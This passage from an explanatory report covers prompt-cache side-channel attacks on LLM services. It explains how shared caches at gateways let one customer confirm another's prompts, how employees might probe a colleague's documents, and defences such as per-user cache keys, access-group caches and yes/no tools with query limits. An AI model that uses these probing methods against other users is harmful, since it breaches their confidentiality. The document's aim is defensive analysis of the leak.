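Intermediaries have brought back cache sharing between customers. A gateway such as OpenRouter gives companies access to many providers' models, but it often forwards every customer's requests under its own account, so the provider sees a single customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called them directly, but some at all three when requests went through OpenRouter. At Groq, every test prompt from one customer benefited from another customer's cache, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. Sharing disappeared when customers had OpenRouter use their own provider accounts.

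*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same leak in all five open-source gateways tested with a shared account. On OpenRouter, the leak affected 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic considered. An attacker doesn't need to time the responses if the provider reports how many tokens came from the cache.

This attack reveals much less than reading the prompt would. The attacker has to reproduce the text exactly from its first token, so the attack is best suited to confirming a guess, such as whether a leaked document is genuine and in use. Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, because a single wrong token ends the search and the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache. Sun and colleagues overcame these difficulties on one commercial route and recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted,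 which carried 16 bits, slightly more than a four-digit PIN. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three earlier attacks reconstructed prompts with complete success, but those worked in controlled settings.

Separating organisations doesn't separate Ruth from Viktor, because both belong to Calder Pumps. Gu and colleagues mention the risk that an employee could probe for what the chief executive has sent. Viktor could do little from the assistant's chat window, because the harness puts its own text first. If he could call the model directly through the company's account, he might be able to test whether a draft board paper he had found was the real one.

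Providers offer partial remedies. OpenAI lets developers give each user a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent such probing. When Fahey examined the key in 2025, it only influenced which server handled a request and did not guarantee separation between users. Anthropic separates caches by workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) on its own platform, but only by organisation on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock. A company that runs its own model can make each cache lookup depend on the user's verified identity as well as the text, as *Governing the KV Cache* proposes.

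*Mirage* (2026) notes that giving every user a separate cache loses the savings from text that users share. A company can keep most of those savings by giving one cache to each group of people with the same access rights. Everyone in the group is allowed to read whatever is in it, so a fast response reveals at most that a colleague has used a document recently. All users can also share the cache for public instructions at the start of the prompt. Sun and colleagues modelled splitting the cache after that public part and found that it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

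### Secrets the assistant has to use

Filtering guarantees that a restricted document has no effect on the output, so it can't help when the document should have an effect. For example, when Bob asks for a meeting, Alice's assistant needs her private calendar to suggest a day when she is free. The reply "7th May" is useful if the date comes from her calendar, but the same reply is a leak if the date comes from the revenue report.

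Sometimes a small program can use the secret so that the model doesn't have to. A calendar tool could give the model three free dates and nothing else. An assistant buying parts for Calder Pumps could submit each price to a program that checks it against the company's limit and returns only yes or no. Each answer reveals at most one bit about the limit, but six well-chosen prices are enough to identify one of 64 possible limits, so the program should also restrict how many prices the assistant can try.

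Ruth could do something similar by hand by marking all test-rig bookings after April as provisional in the workshop calendar, which Viktor is allowed to read. His assistant would then warn him not to count on June, without having seen the board paper. The mark might make an observant engineer suspicious, but Ruth would have decided exactly how much to disclose, and the model would have nothing more to reveal.

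But she can't prepare for every question. Viktor might ask whether to spend £20,000 on a new fixture for the Leeds workshop, or whether to buy a house nearby. A good answer depends on the closure, and no calendar entry will supply it. The assistant could pass such questions to Ruth, but if it did this only for questions the closure affects, Viktor could learn something from which ones it passed on. The harness would have to choose which questions to pass on by a rule that doesn't depend on the board paper, such as sending her every question about spending more than £5,000.
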